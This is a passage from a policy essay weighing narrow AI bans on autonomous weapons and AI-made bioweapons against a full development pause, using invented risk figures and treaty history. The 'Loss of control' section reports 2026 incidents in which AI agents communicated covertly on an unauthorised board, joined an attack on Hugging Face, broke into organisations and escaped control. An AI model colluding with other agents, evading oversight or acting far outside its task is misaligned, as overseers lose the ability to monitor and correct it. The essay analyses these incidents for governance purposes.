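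The combined effect of several safeguards is easy to overestimate. If access controls and detection would each stop half of trained groups on their own, together they would stop three-quarters, provided they fail independently. But a group careful enough to obtain DNA without attracting notice is probably also good at avoiding detection, so the true figure would be lower.

The strategy does not depend on a pause. Guerra told Owens that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, which supports acting early with narrow measures but doesn't address what AI systems might do without instructions.

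### Loss of control and the incidents of 2026

Scher and colleagues write that a halt is the "only acceptable mitigation" for the danger that AI systems will acquire goals their makers did not intend and take power from humans. On this view, a narrow ban cannot replace a pause, however well it works.

Events in 2026 made the concern less theoretical. After the July attack on Hugging Face, METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. thezvi stresses that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to such a board, and noticed only after the attack. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. According to the letter from Senator Sanders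 that thezvi reprints, Meta also reported that a model had escaped its control.

None of this would have breached a ban on autonomous weapons or on AI-made biological weapons. Even a broader ban on using AI for criminal hacking would have been hard to apply, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so prosecutors would have had no criminal purpose to prove.

The incidents are good evidence that a leading company can fail to notice what its agents are doing, and that agents can work together far outside their assigned task. They are weaker evidence that a catastrophe is coming, because OpenAI contained the agents and METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, which is very different from seeking power over people.

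Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, argues that it is no longer rational for anyone at a frontier company to work on making models more capable. He thinks that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to stop too. thezvi did not go that far, but in August he was much less confident that Irving was wrong than he had been two weeks earlier.

Supporters of narrow bans can reply that the zero in the first table is too low. An AI system that escaped control would need some means of doing harm, and narrow rules could remove a few of them. A DNA company that screens its orders would also screen orders from an AI agent. If a government keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions, a malfunctioning system has no launch authority to misuse. If such rules reduced the loss-of-control risk by only a twentieth, they would remove 0.25 points, twice as much as the limits on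 autonomous weapons do. The package's total would rise to 0.79 points, and the threshold for the pause would rise to 7.9%.

Scher and colleagues reply that they expect superintelligence to open up technologies nobody has yet thought of, which a treaty cannot list in advance. This argument is strong for a system far more capable than any human, but weaker for agents like those of 2026, which could break into a company yet still depended on computers that their developer could disconnect.

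Negotiators could also write a narrow rule for this kind of incident. It might require companies to isolate agents during dangerous tests, let outsiders monitor the tests, and report any escape within days. Companies could otherwise develop AI as they liked. Such a rule would have applied directly to the July attack, but it would depend on companies knowing how to contain their agents, and stronger models may be harder to contain.

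### When general models gain the banned ability

A narrow ban can also become less effective even if everyone obeys it. If it covers only specialised biological models, companies can still improve general models, which may acquire the same abilities.

This is already happening to some extent. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. It describes a change that took months, over successive generations of models. The laboratory trial with novices showed that a plan is far from a weapon. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general agents may increasingly operate several biological tools at once. They could plan experiments,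 direct automated laboratories and use the results to improve a design. A user who cannot run a specialised tool could then have an agent run it.

If general models reduced the biological scope by a quarter each year, it would fall from 0.6 to about 0.19 after four years. The biological gain would fall from 0.42 to 0.13 points, even if every state kept its promises.

Limits on computation become outdated in a similar way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous value every year. At that rate, an ability that takes a training run of 10²⁴ operations today would take one of 10²² in a little over four years. Their draft treaty would forbid the first run but allow the second without approval. To counter this, the draft also restricts research, which a narrow ban does not, although Scher and colleagues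 concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

Negotiators can slow this loss by defining rules by what a model can do, regardless of its type, and by regulating physical steps. For example, a requirement to screen DNA orders remains useful when a general model replaces a specialised one. The rules also need frequent review. Most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey were wrong by about five years on the virology test, and the BWC holds a review conference only every five years.

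A rule on capabilities can restrict much more than its supporters intended. Amodei's June proposal, as Ryan describes it, would have independent assessors test all models above a computation threshold. Governments could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. If the newest models could not pass, companies could not release them. Companies could still train models, so the rule would fall short of a full pause, but it would place much of the same burden on developers. A government that supports such a rule because it seems modest should decide in advance whether it would still enforce the rule if the newest models failed.

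### Whether a small agreement helps a larger one

The two bans could matter more for their effect on a later pause than for the risk they remove directly. Supporters of a first step expect small agreements to build trust and working institutions, while critics expect them to use up the political will for anything larger.

Scher and colleagues, who want the strictest pause, describe a hypothetical path to it that begins with narrow commitments. First, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for certain purposes and not to be the first to use it in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Later they would open secure channels between officials, disclose their most consequential AI systems in confidence and give notice of major training runs. They would then test ways of monitoring chips before adopting the full treaty. Scher and colleagues do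 not present this path as a recommendation, but it suggests that a narrow ban and a pause need not compete.

Ryan draws a similar lesson from nuclear history, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with rivals as well as friends. He accepts that the collapse of the BWC talks in 2001 showed how difficult inspections can be, and sees that as a reason to start designing them early.

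The critics' worry is also reasonable. Once leaders have signed something, they can claim to have dealt with AI. Journalists and voters turn to other subjects, and companies can cite the new rules as a reason to oppose more. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be particularly useful to such leaders and companies, because it sounds impressive but would add little to existing law.

A narrow agreement can weaken pressure for a broader one or help lead to it, and there are historical examples of both. The preamble of the 1963 test ban declared the aim of ending all nuclear tests. But fallout had frightened the public most, and after it declined, pressure for a complete ban weakened. States did not adopt a comprehensive treaty until 1996. Negotiators of the BWC separated biological weapons from chemical ones to get an agreement, but Article IX committed the parties to keep negotiating on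 chemical weapons. They concluded a chemical weapons treaty, with inspectors, in 1993, though the end of the Cold War probably helped more than that commitment did.

Even the successful example took two decades, which is far too slow for anyone who expects AI to become uncontrollable within a few years. For them, a vague promise of further talks is nearly useless. A narrow agreement that set a date for talks on frontier models would be more useful.

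With the invented numbers, agreeing to the package removes 0.54 points directly, and each point it adds to the chance of a pause removes another 0.04. If the package instead lowers that chance by 13.5 points, its direct benefit is cancelled out. If it raises the chance by 5 points, the total reduction is 0.74 points.

The chance of a pause can fall by 13.5 percentage points only if it was at least 13.5% to begin with. If it was 10%, the package could destroy at most 0.4 points of expected benefit, which is less than it gains. If it was 30% and the package halved it, the loss would be 0.6 points, which is more than the package gains. So the more likely someone thinks a pause is, the more reason they have to fear that a small deal will weaken support for it, because there is more support to lose.

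### What a pause would leave untouched

A full pause would leave existing weapons and AI models in use, and engineers could still improve a drone's recognition software with small training runs. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that by mid-2025 had already exceeded the training limit in their draft treaty. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, and Scher and colleagues concede that stopping people from using those is not feasible. Their treaty would instead ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, to prevent large improvements. Smaller changes would remain possible, and users might find better ways to instruct an old model. Scher and colleagues want a technical body to watch for such improvements, because a new method could suddenly make an old model much better at a dangerous task.

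Delaying a pause makes this problem worse. A pause in 2023 would have left the public with models that gave little help in biology, but a pause now would leave in place models that Anthropic no longer says are too weak to help with dangerous biological research. Controlling how people use those models, as well as how companies train new ones, would require more invasive monitoring than the draft treaty provides.

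The draft also lets activities that its technical body considers safe, including medical technology, exceed the training limit under supervision. A large biological model for designing vaccines could qualify. The supervisors would then need rules on which dangerous abilities to test for and who may use the model, much as they would under a narrow agreement.

On these numbers, the package would keep about four-fifths of its value even with a pause in force. After a pause removed its 4 points of risk, 1.5 points of biological risk and the full point from autonomous weapons would remain. The package would remove about 0.32 points of the biological risk and 0.12 points of the weapons risk, or 0.44 in all.
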